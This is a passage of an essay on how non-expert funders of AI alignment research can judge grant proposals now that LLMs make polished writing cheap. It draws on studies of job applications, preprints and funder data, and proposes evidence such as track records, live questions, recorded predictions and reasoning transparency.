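The descriptions probably mattered too. Hoogeveen and colleagues wrote all of theirs in the same plain style, so readers had to judge the idea itself and couldn't be influenced by differences in the researchers' prose. People who read the original papers had to work out what the finding was, and may have taken the formal language as a sign that the researchers had been careful. A funder might therefore judge better from a short, neutral description by someone with no stake in the grant than from the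 applicant's own account.

### Which cues carry over to AI research

The cues that helped outsiders were mostly facts that don't depend on the writing, such as the number of participants, the type of study and the strength of the evidence. A layperson can ask for roughly equivalent facts about alignment research, including how many AI systems a team tested and whether it compared its method with a simpler one. But somebody has to supply these facts, and for a proposal they would have to come from the team's earlier work or a pilot study.

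Plausibility is harder for outsiders to judge in research on neural networks than in research on human behavior. People have watched other people all their lives, so they have some basis for doubting that a heavy clipboard makes a job candidate seem more suitable, one of the findings that failed to replicate. They have no such experience of what happens inside a neural network. A claim about one may seem plausible only because the proposal offers a good analogy, in which case the reader is still judging the writing.

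## Does good prose still tell a funder anything when AI can write it?

A funder can probably learn very little from polished prose now, because an applicant with unsound research can get it from an LLM in minutes. Nobody has tested this by checking the soundness of grant proposals written before and after LLMs became available. The best evidence comes from an online job market, where researchers could see whether the people who wrote good applications went on to do good work.

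### When polish costs nothing

Spence argued that a signal must cost weak candidates more than strong ones. Human editing already came close to breaking this condition, because either group could buy it for 250 New Zealand dollars a paper. LLMs remove most of the remaining cost for everyone.

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of proposals were sound, and 60 per cent of the sound ones and 45 per cent of the unsound ones were clear. If LLMs raised the last two figures to 95 and 93 per cent, 285 of every 1,000 proposals would be sound and clear, and 651 would be unsound and clear. A clear proposal would then be sound 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a proposal picked at random, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.02. The gain from funding only clear proposals would shrink from about six extra sound projects per 100 grants to less than half a project.

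LLMs also threaten the value of clear explanations as evidence of research quality. A team that invents an account of its method still risks getting caught, but an LLM can now write that account in seconds. If nobody will ever check it, faking a clear explanation takes almost as little effort as fixing the grammar.

In theory, making writing easier could also make it a stronger signal. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* presents the economist Bo Cowgill's argument that the effect depends on who gains most from AI. Candidates look more alike if the weak ones gain most, but the gap between them widens if the skilled ones do, perhaps because they notice the mistakes in an LLM's draft. In Cowgill's experiments with job candidates and entrepreneurs, AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School.

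### What happened to job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found a larger change on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small one-off tasks. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs and had an LLM score a large share of the applications from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the job.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored applications. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Among hired workers, the same difference in tailoring went with a roughly 5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, it improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for about $15 less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the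 job well.

The applications' scores were more spread out than before, but a high score no longer meant that the worker had made an effort. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the ones that workers spent longer on scored lower. The time a worker spent still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the text.

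Even before ChatGPT, employers seem to have paid extra only for tailored applications. Galdin and Silbert separately scored applications for good English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant skills and experience, and this score had no clear effect on whom employers hired. A worker can polish one application and paste it everywhere, so polish was little evidence of how much care they would take over a particular job. A funder who gives credit for good English may be relying on a signal that was never very informative.

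Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it introduced the AI tool. The link between tailoring and whether an employer contacted the applicant weakened by 52 per cent, starting in the first month. People who wrote their own letters also got less credit for tailoring them, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool. Employers paid more attention to work histories, which favours established workers over newcomers.

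It is less clear how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall rates of hiring or job completion in the five months after the tool arrived.

These applications are also very different from grant proposals. Workers typically spent a minute or two on each, so an LLM could easily match them, while a proposal may take weeks and gives a reader far more to question. On the other hand, employers find out quickly whether they chose well, and the link between tailoring and callbacks fell most among those who had hired recently. Research funders get much less feedback, so they may be slower to adjust.

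### Complex writing in research papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. To detect LLM use, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and noted which words became more or less common. They then looked for the same pattern in newer abstracts.

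They measured complexity with the Flesch score, reversed so that longer words and sentences count as more complex. Among preprints that showed no sign of an LLM, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. The relationship was reversed among LLM-assisted preprints, and promotional language followed the same pattern in both groups.

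Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found the same reversal using reviewers' scores instead of publication. This check is especially useful because it includes rejected papers and comes from a field where many alignment researchers publish.

The study measured complexity, which is closer to the opposite of what most people mean by good writing. A funder who preferred simple writing would have favoured the less publishable papers among those written by humans, and the more publishable ones among those written with LLMs. So the results don't show that good writing used to indicate good research and now indicates the opposite. Publication also measures perceived quality, and some reviewers may have marked papers down because they sounded like ChatGPT, whether or not the research was sound.

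The reversal may partly reflect how much authors revised. LLM-assisted papers had more complex writing on average, so authors who left the LLM's text alone would tend to score high on complexity. Careless authors might leave it alone more often. The job data fit this explanation, since Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing an AI draft.

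The data also end in June 2024, and LLMs and the way researchers use them have changed a lot since then. A funder shouldn't use this study as a reason to reject proposals with complicated sentences.

### AI in grant proposals

Proposals are harder to study than papers because rejected ones are usually confidential. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,700 proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. About 4,100 went to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The study also analyses the abstracts of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies funded.

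They estimated LLM use from word patterns, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did, and compared proposals by the same researcher, so differences in talent or reputation between researchers can't easily explain the results. At NIH, a proposal with fairly high LLM use (the 75th percentile) was about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with fairly low use (the 25th). At NSF there was no clear difference.

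NIH grants with more LLM use also led to about 5 per cent more papers in the first year or two, but there was no clear increase in papers among the most cited 5 per cent in their field. So NIH panels don't seem to have funded well-written proposals that produced nothing. But the extra papers could come from faster writing rather than better research. A researcher who writes proposals with an LLM probably writes papers with one too, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints after they started using LLMs. At NSF, LLM use had no clear link with the number of papers.

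Proposals with more LLM use were also more like the ones the agency had funded the year before. Funded projects with high LLM use ranked about 4 or 5 points lower in distinctiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with low use. To test whether LLMs had only made the wording more alike, Qian and colleagues had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, so the ideas seem to have become more conventional.

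Qian and colleagues stress that they can't show LLMs caused any of this. Researchers may use LLMs more when they propose something routine. A conventional idea can also be sound. But the pattern should worry funders of AI alignment research more than most funders, because specialists disagree about which approaches could work, and a funder may want to back several different ones.

### More proposals with higher scores

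The Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, a large European scheme, show what panels may face when nearly every proposal looks good. The scheme rejects any proposal that scores below 70 per cent. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula) reports that only about 5 per cent of proposals scored that low in the 2025 round, compared with about 20 per cent in earlier years. *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025* (Eekhout, 2026) reports that in most subjects a proposal needed more than 96 per cent to win one of the main European fellowships.

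Bulla and Mikula blame LLMs, but the timing casts a little doubt on that explanation. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, describes their data as steady from 2018 to 2024 and then jumping in 2025, when ChatGPT had been available for almost three years. LLMs could still be the cause if applicants adopted them late, or if the models only recently became good enough to write a whole proposal.

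Stronger applicants are another possible explanation. *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (European Commission, 2025) reports that applications rose by almost 65 per cent in a year, with a larger rise than usual among researchers based outside the EU. A news report, *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%*, suggests that science cuts in the United States and a European recruitment campaign prompted many of the applications.

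But an influx of strong applicants wouldn't reduce the number of weak proposals. If 20 per cent of the roughly 10,200 proposals evaluated in the 2024 round fell short, that is about 2,040, while 5 per cent of the 16,800 evaluated in 2025 is only about 840. Even if every additional proposal had cleared the threshold, around 12 per cent of the 2025 total should still have fallen short. So weaker applicants must also have written better proposals, stayed away, or met more generous reviewers. LLMs could easily explain better proposals, but we can't tell from the scores which of the three happened.

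If LLMs are responsible, they have damaged peer review where it worked best, in separating weak proposals from strong ones. The NIH data suggested that reviewers can do this but can hardly rank the strong ones. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, similarly said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) that when every proposal is well written, "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same".

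Other funders are also getting more applications. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders, in countries including the UK, Canada and China, rose by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, with most of the rise in the last year. Increases ranged from 14 per cent for a British Academy fellowship to 142 per cent for the Marie Curie scheme. Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think AI is a large part of the cause, but wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" its role (Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) also points to tighter finances in the UK, because researchers with fewer places to apply compete harder for the grants that remain.

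For a non-expert funder, the extra applications could do more harm than the loss of the signal. Suppose the 1,000 proposals in the example become 1,570, and only 10 per cent of the extra ones are sound. The share of sound proposals then falls from 30 to 23 per cent, so a funder choosing at random would back seven fewer sound projects for every 100 it funded. The same staff would also have 36 per cent less time to read each proposal.

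### Banning AI-written proposals

Some funders have banned AI-written proposals. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. NLnet (2026), a foundation that funds digital infrastructure, had allowed moderate use of AI if applicants documented it, but in October 2026 it banned generative AI for writing proposals, except to support accessibility needs. Its director of strategy, Michiel Leenaars, described "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance", and said the ones involving AI were generally of much lower quality than usual.

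This is valuable testimony from a funder that has processed thousands of applications, but it probably makes AI-assisted proposals look worse than they are. Staff can only judge the AI use that they notice or that applicants admit. If a good researcher thoroughly revised an LLM's draft and didn't mention it, staff would have counted them as a good human writer.

The same problem makes bans hard to enforce. Rees says attempts to detect AI writing produce a huge number of false positives. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for words that LLMs overuse. After ChatGPT came out, these words became 27 per cent more common at NIH, 52 per cent at NSF and 54 per cent at UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. They have since become less common at NSF and UKRI, but this doesn't mean that applicants have stopped using LLMs, because newer models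 may use those words less or applicants may have learned to delete them.

A ban on AI writing that a funder can't enforce may make prose even less useful as a signal. Applicants who obey the ban will write less smoothly than those who don't, so a reader who rewards polish will favor applicants who broke the rules.

### What AI editing could improve

LLMs also help people whose research is better than their English. The Humboldt Foundation, a German funder, welcomes AI in applications partly for this reason (*The use of generative AI*, 2025). Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose by 43 to 89 per cent among LLM users with Asian names working in Asia, compared with 24 to 46 per cent among those with Caucasian names working in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is in the expected direction.

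In the earlier example, rejecting every unclear proposal removed half of the sound proposals from second-language writers and 30 per cent of those from native speakers. If LLMs made 95 per cent of sound proposals clear in both groups, the same rule would remove only 5 per cent of each group's sound proposals. The rule would be much less unfair, but almost useless for finding sound research.

Expert reviewers might even become more accurate if LLMs made every proposal equally polished. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum, in equal parts, of a proposal's soundness, its polish and the reviewer's own quirks. If polish is unrelated to soundness, the score has a correlation of 0.58 with soundness. Equal polish would raise that to 0.71, because differences in polish would no longer affect the score. Scores would improve even if polish had been a weak sign of soundness, as long as the correlation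 between the two was below about 0.37.

Non-experts don't get this benefit, because they can judge a proposal's polish but not its soundness. If polish and soundness had a correlation of 0.2, a funder that always backed the more polished of two proposals would pick the sounder one about 56 per cent of the time. Once all proposals are equally polished, the funder can only guess. LLMs could therefore help funders with expert reviewers and hurt those without them.

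This calculation assumes that a proposal's soundness is as easy to see as it was before LLMs. It may now be harder to see, since an LLM can cover a gap in the method with plausible detail, and evaluators in the Columbia experiments got worse at recognising skill. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger for expert reviewers of grant proposals.

LLMs may also improve the research plan itself. If an applicant learns from an LLM that a study has no comparison group, and adds one before the money is spent, the research has improved. Munger's claim that better proposals don't benefit society the way better papers do therefore seems too strong. Munger's reasons are that a proposal contains no knowledge and that one applicant's gain is another's loss.

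### Is bad prose a warning sign now?

In the example, an unclear proposal is about as bad a sign with LLMs as it was before them, even if anyone can now have good prose. Of the 1,000 proposals, 64 are still unclear, and 15 of those (23 per cent) are sound. Before LLMs, 24 per cent of the unclear ones were sound. But there are now far fewer unclear proposals, so a funder can't narrow the field much by rejecting them.

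Even this assumes that unsound proposals are slightly more likely to be unclear. That might no longer be true, because the people who still write badly may differ from those who did before. Some couldn't be bothered to spend ten minutes with an LLM, which is a bad sign. Others distrust the technology, don't want to give a company their unpublished ideas, or are obeying a ban. At NLnet, clumsy English may now show only that the applicant followed the rules and was writing in a second language.

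Missing content is probably a better warning sign than clumsy sentences. An LLM can fix the grammar of a proposal to detect deception in AI systems, but it can't accurately describe how the team will decide which answers are deceptive unless the team supplies that information. Without it, the LLM may invent a method or write a fluent paragraph that avoids the question. In the past, a funder might reasonably have blamed such a gap on the applicant's English, but now that applicants can get help with that, they more likely haven't worked out the answer.

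## What evidence can a non-expert alignment funder use instead of prose?

The best evidence a non-expert can get is probably finished work that other people rely on. The next best is a specific claim that would embarrass the applicant if it proved false. Collecting either takes more effort than reading a proposal. Both are also weaker evidence in AI alignment than in most fields because researchers disagree about what counts as progress, so a team can have an excellent record of solving problems that other researchers think are unimportant.

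### Who funds alignment research

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, charities and AI companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and funded 60, about 60 per cent of the shortlist.

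AISI made its largest cut at the first stage, when it had the least to read. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), applicants first sent links to five pieces of past work, up to 500 words each on the problem and the deliverables, and 200 words on the budget. AISI scheduled one week to assess all the applications. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an assigned research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors judged the results. Because every shortlisted applicant got this help, the final proposals were a worse guide to who writes well, but that doesn't matter if the funder wants to know who has a good plan.

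Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, asks for even less at first. Applicants to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, started with a 300-word expression of interest. Those with promising ideas sent more detail. A short video call was then usually enough to decide on a small grant, while larger grants required further discussion of the funder's biggest doubts.

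The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on a regularly changing group of independent assessors, according to SFF text that Granted AI reposted. SFF plans to give $20 million to $40 million this year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes smaller grants in many subjects.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company's pledge is worth $75 billion, though it is unclear how much will go to alignment. Some of the new donors know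 a lot about AI, but an engineer who builds language models may still be unable to judge a proof in learning theory.

Few people are available to help them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be at least $17 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also describes a shortage of grantmakers. The supply of good projects is another limit. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

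Many new donors will probably hand the decision to a grantmaker, but they need much the same evidence to choose one.

### Do funders need written criteria?

In 2025, the head of an AI policy group that had run out of money complained that the main AI safety funders judged most policy applications without formal criteria. Several had rejected the group in short emails without scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund, another AI safety funder, scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those with a high enough average, but it had no written rules for assigning scores. The group's head argued that without such rules, staff can drift into funding whatever they like, and applicants can't tell what to aim for.

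A manager of that fund replied that no functional fund has formal criteria, and that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

The manager's first claim is wrong, since both the Alignment Project and ESRC, the UK social science funder, publish their criteria. Gaming is a more serious worry, but a funder can reduce it by keeping the right to overrule a score and recording its reasons when it does. The critic had an obvious interest in the matter and was mostly talking about political advocacy, where success is even harder to define than in technical research.

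Even with criteria, a funder has to judge the technical work, which is the hardest part. AISI asks whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver, but a non-expert can't tell whether a plan for detecting deception in AI systems is feasible. ESRC's reviewers had criteria and a grading scale, and they still agreed very little.

Some funders have also decided not to explain every grant publicly. Coefficient Giving's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* rejects near-comprehensive explanation as a goal because the funder's mission is to give as effectively as it can. But a funder can still record its reasons privately. This is especially useful to non-experts, who otherwise can't check later whether they chose a proposal for its evidence or its style.

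### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the arguments the experts make, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, but Goldman thought they could get some evidence from how experts debate each other. Suppose a critic says that a deception detector has only learned to flag long answers. The team that built it replies that it also works when honest and deceptive answers are equally long, and the critic has no response. A listener who understands none of the technical details then has some reason to favour the team.

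Goldman warned that "stylistic polish" can make skilled debaters seem better informed than they are. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating. His example is climate change, where industry-funded sceptics can give smooth replies to everything. Levy seems right about polished performers. A debate is more useful for identifying people who can't answer an obvious objection at all, though an LLM can now help them write a plausible answer.

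Agreement among experts is better evidence, provided they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose 30 per cent of proposals are sound, and an expert endorses 60 per cent of sound ones and 30 per cent of unsound ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 30 to 46 per cent. A second expert who is equally accurate and fully independent raises it to 63 per cent. But if the second expert copies the first, it stays at 46 per cent. Goldman showed that the second endorsement also adds no evidence if the second expert only sometimes follows the first, but is equally likely to do so whether the first is right or wrong.

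Funders in a small field risk copying their judgments from the same people. One SFF assessor told the policy group that they had mainly deferred to the opinions of people in Washington. If three other funders had consulted the same people, four rejections would have provided little more evidence than one.

Levy objects that judging whether experts are independent enough takes expertise, because scientists constantly have to rely on each other's work. A funder can partly judge this by asking each adviser how they formed their opinion. Someone who ran the team's code has given the funder new information, while someone who heard good things at a conference probably hasn't.

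In alignment, the verdict also depends on which experts a funder asks. Open Philanthropy's call listed 21 research areas and marked its favourites, including tests of control (monitoring and restricting AI systems that might be working against their developers) and practical uses of interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system). It set a high bar for completely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an essay by an anonymous grantmaker, sets out almost the opposite preferences. The grantmaker wants ambitious theory that might apply to superintelligence, and is mostly not excited by control, interpretability or tests of what AI systems can do.

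The disagreement is mainly about what the research is for. The anonymous grantmaker thinks that tests can reveal a problem but can't solve it, that control won't be enough for superintelligence, and that interpretability will help people build dangerous systems before it helps anyone align those systems. Someone who expects the next few generations of AI to be the critical ones could agree with much of this and still fund control.

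A funder should ask experts separately whether the method is likely to do what the applicants claim and whether it would matter if it did. Experts from rival camps may well agree on the first question, but their answers to the second depend on their beliefs about the future of AI. Averaging those answers could hide the disagreement the funder most needs to understand.

### Qualifications and interests

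Goldman treated degrees and professional posts as a form of agreement among experts, because established members of a field award them. Few institutions certify people in alignment, and both AISI and Open Philanthropy invited applications from researchers who were new to the field. A doctorate in statistics is good evidence of statistical skill, but weak evidence that someone has picked an important alignment problem.

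Qualifications still help with basic screening. An evaluator who has worked for both ACX Grants and SFF checks that each applicant is a real person with a roughly suitable background, because some people invent identities and others apply for work far beyond their abilities. The evaluator also values rare technical skill, partly because a capable person who has spent years on a project presumably believes in it. However, the evaluator thinks mathematics and software have become weaker signals now that AI can do more of the work.

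An outsider can often check researchers' interests more easily than their arguments. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to study their more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify asking who paid for a study.

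AI companies often fund alignment research. According to AISI, OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. These companies may want to solve alignment, but they also benefit from research suggesting that their products are safe enough to sell. A funder can ask applicants and advisers about their employers, grants and shares. Donors who got rich from Anthropic should ask themselves the same question, since they may find it harder to back research that could lower the company's value.

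Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was harder for a novice to detect. Researchers competing with neighbouring fields for money might all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If so, a second opinion from the same field won't help much. A funder could also ask a statistician who has never applied for an alignment grant whether the numbers support the conclusion.

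### Track records and finished work

Goldman thought an expert's past results might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice who can't judge an answer when it is given may be able to check it later, because a question that is hard for outsiders at one time can become easy. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. If someone keeps getting such questions right, a novice can conclude that they have specialist knowledge without understanding it.

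Alignment has a few questions like this. Open Philanthropy's call describes experiments in which researchers plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in a language model and test whether standard safety techniques can find or remove it. If another group planted ten backdoors and an applicant's method found eight, a funder could understand that result without understanding the method. The funder should also ask how many backdoors the method reported in models that had none. A good record on such tests shows that a team can do difficult technical work, but it doesn't test the team's biggest claim, which is about more capable systems.

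When a project is a long shot, its failure is weaker evidence against the team than it looks. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the fund is willing to back work that will probably fail, provided success would be valuable enough. Suppose the best teams succeed with 20 per cent of such projects and the others with 10 per cent. After five projects each, a funder who rejected every team without a success would exclude about 33 per cent of the best teams and 59 per cent of the others. So for this kind of research, a funder should look at how a team carried out its failed projects, and whether it reported them.

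A funder can also ask who has used an applicant's work. A researcher who builds an experiment on someone else's software loses weeks if the software doesn't work, so they risk more by using it than by citing it. The funder can contact two or three users and ask what they did with the work and what went wrong. The ACX and SFF evaluator similarly prefers applicants who list concrete accomplishments with links to the work.

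There is only indirect evidence that other researchers' use of a piece of work indicates its quality. Citations were a poor guide to whether findings replicated, although researchers in systems biology cited reproducible models more often than irreproducible ones, perhaps because they could build on them. Like expert agreement, wide use also doesn't establish that the work serves the funder's goal. Thousands of people might use a test of AI behaviour because it is convenient, and the anonymous grantmaker would still doubt that it helps with superintelligence.

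There is little public evidence about how past alignment grants turned out. Hazell writes that funders like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that wouldn't otherwise have existed, and Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers had moved into safety and done impactful work. The ACX and SFF evaluator used to dismiss training programmes, but changed their mind partly because graduates of one, MATS, went on to do good alignment research. All three have reasons to take a favourable view, because Hazell is a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy is a funder, and the evaluator now works on building up research fields. Talented people might have done good work without the grant or the training.

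A more convincing check would compare every grant from a given year, including the failures, with the applications that only just missed out. Judges with no stake in the result would assess what each group had produced, ideally without knowing who got the money. A new donor choosing between grantmakers could ask each one for a comparison like this, or at least for a full list of past grants instead of the highlights.

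### References from people with something to lose

References from people the applicant chooses are nearly worthless on their own, as are the scores from reviewers nominated by ESRC applicants. A friend loses nothing if a project they praised fails, but honest criticism may end the friendship.

A funder can look instead for people who have been willing to commit time or money to the applicant or their work, such as a former manager who tried to rehire them or a researcher who spent a year extending their results. A rival's praise is also informative, because the rival may lose a grant by giving it. None of these people is neutral, but they don't all have the same interests.

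Specific questions make vague praise harder to give. The funder could ask a former colleague what the applicant has been wrong about and how the applicant found out, or whether the colleague would stake their own job on a project run by the applicant. Asking by phone and promising confidentiality is best, since people are more cautious in writing.

Making reviews public could put referees' reputations at stake. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where people can publish assessments of AI safety grants and build a public record of good or bad judgement. This could help donors find reliable advisers, but only once enough of the projects have succeeded or failed. Until then, a reviewer's reputation will depend on how thoughtful the reviews seem, so readers will still be judging prose.

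Many grantmakers avoid the problem by funding people they know. The ACX and SFF evaluator considers personal knowledge of an applicant much stronger evidence than anything in a stranger's application. The anonymous grantmaker prefers to fund people they have seen doing good work, and doesn't mind if they are friends. This makes sense, because an applicant can polish a proposal more easily than several years of behaviour. But a new donor can only get this evidence through someone else's contacts, who will have their own favourites.

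### Questions for the applicant

Funders can ask applicants live questions to test whether they understand their own proposals. The text no longer shows this, because an LLM can write it. Half-hour conversations with all 800 of the Alignment Project's applicants would take 400 hours, which is impractical, but speaking only to the 101 on the shortlist would take about 50.

A funder can ask the applicant for the strongest objection to the project and who holds it, then ask that person whether the applicant's summary is fair. The critic can catch a misdescription even if the applicant's answer charmed the funder. This gives a non-expert some evidence about whether the applicant understands the criticism, without requiring the funder to decide who is right.

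A funder can also ask what result would change the applicant's mind. Suppose a team says it would abandon its deception detector if the detector did no better than asking the AI system whether it had lied. This is a specific comparison, which the funder can write into the grant. If the team says only that it would "reassess the approach in light of the findings", the funder should ask which findings. A team that still can't name any probably hasn't designed a real test, unless the project is exploratory and the team admits it.

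The funder could also ask about details the proposal leaves out, such as how the team chose its test cases, what it tried first, and which part of the plan is most likely to fail. People who have done the work usually give specific, untidy answers. An applicant could get help from an LLM during a video call, but follow-up questions about their past experiments make this harder.

There is little direct evidence from grantmaking for any of these questions. Interviews also bring back the problem of persuasive style, since some people are better talkers and a second-language speaker may struggle with a rapid exchange. Sending the main questions a day ahead and accepting written corrections afterwards would help. The interviewer should also write down the applicant's claims before any overall impression.

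### Predictions recorded in advance

Alignment outcomes arrive late, but many experiments produce results within a year. Applicants can predict these results before they start, and anyone can check the predictions afterwards. For example, the Alignment Project funded Stanford researchers studying a method that could make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. According to AISI, they will test whether a technical change speeds up training, and whether predictability can help steer AI systems towards safer behaviour. The researchers could predict the speedup, and a funder who doesn't understand the method could compare their prediction with the measured result.

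Applicants might protect themselves by predicting something easy, so the funder can ask a sceptical researcher to predict the same result. Suppose the team gives its detector a 90 per cent chance of catching at least 60 of 100 planted deceptions in a new AI system, and the sceptic gives it 30 per cent. If the detector succeeds, the funder should triple the odds that the team understands the problem better than the sceptic does (90 divided by 30). If it fails, the funder should divide those odds by 7, because the sceptic gave failure a 70 per cent chance and the team gave it 10. If both had said 90 per cent, the result wouldn't help the funder decide which of them to trust.

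One correct prediction could also be luck. If 200 applicants each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about two of them would get nine or more right. Goldman pointed out that lucky guesses are much less likely when a question has many possible answers. A correct prediction that the detector will catch between 60 and 70 of the deceptions is therefore more impressive than a correct prediction that it will "work".

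Forecasts like these can be informative. The human forecasters in the SCORE replication programme did well, but they were mostly judging other people's research, in fields with many past replications to learn from. Applicants predicting their own results are likely to be more optimistic, and a funder can measure the difference only by keeping their predictions and checking them against the results. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety, already includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant.

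### Reasoning transparency

Funders still need to read something, and they can ask for writing that makes claims easier to check. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, described this kind of writing in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). A reader should be able to find out, for example, how the writers collected their data, which analyses they ran, and whether others can see the data.

Muehlhauser thought ordinary scientific papers do some of this well, through methods sections, open data and conflict-of-interest statements. But they often don't state how confident the authors are in each claim, and they may cite a whole book without a page number. A reader then can't tell a well-tested result from a hunch, or check the source in a reasonable time.

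A funder could ask applicants to list the five claims their project most depends on. For each, applicants would give a rough probability that it is true and say whether it rests on their own experiment, someone else's, or their judgement. They would also cite the exact page or file where a reader can check it. An entry might read: "80 per cent confident that the detector works on AI systems it wasn't built for. We have tried two, and the results are in the second table of the linked report." The entry is inelegant, but a reader would know to ask about the two systems.

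Non-experts can check some of a proposal's citations themselves. If four of a proposal's 20 sources don't support the claims attached to them, a funder who picks five at random and reads the relevant pages has about a 72 per cent chance of reading at least one of the four. The funder may need help to interpret a technical source, but can often see that a paper is about a different question.

The funder is asking for a clear explanation and shouldn't give extra credit for polish. A proposal with clumsy English and exact page numbers should score higher than a graceful one without them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Proposal Writing Guidelines*. It says "otherwise well-written proposals" often fail because reviewers can't see why the project would matter to society. It also can't evaluate a plan that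 is too vague about methods, however pleasant it is to read.

Asking applicants to state their confidence as a percentage fails if the funder penalises them for admitting uncertainty, as Müller has seen grant panels do. If applicants learn that writing "60 per cent confident" loses them funding, they will all write 90. The funder should treat the figures as predictions to check later, and should worry more about an applicant who is certain about everything than about one who admits doubt.

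An LLM can also fill in a table of confidence levels and page numbers. Some of the references might be wrong, which is another reason to check a few. Nobody seems to have tested whether transparent proposals lead to sounder research. The argument for them is that they make errors easier to find, which helps only if someone checks.

### Judging the team or the text

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the recent rise in grant applications, urge funders to rely much less on proposals and more on the lead researcher, the team, and their past and current work. Times Higher Education reports that they suggest using AI to profile applicants by the impact of their publications, their collaborations, the variety of their methods and the course of their careers. Funders could then shortlist people whose records match what they claim.

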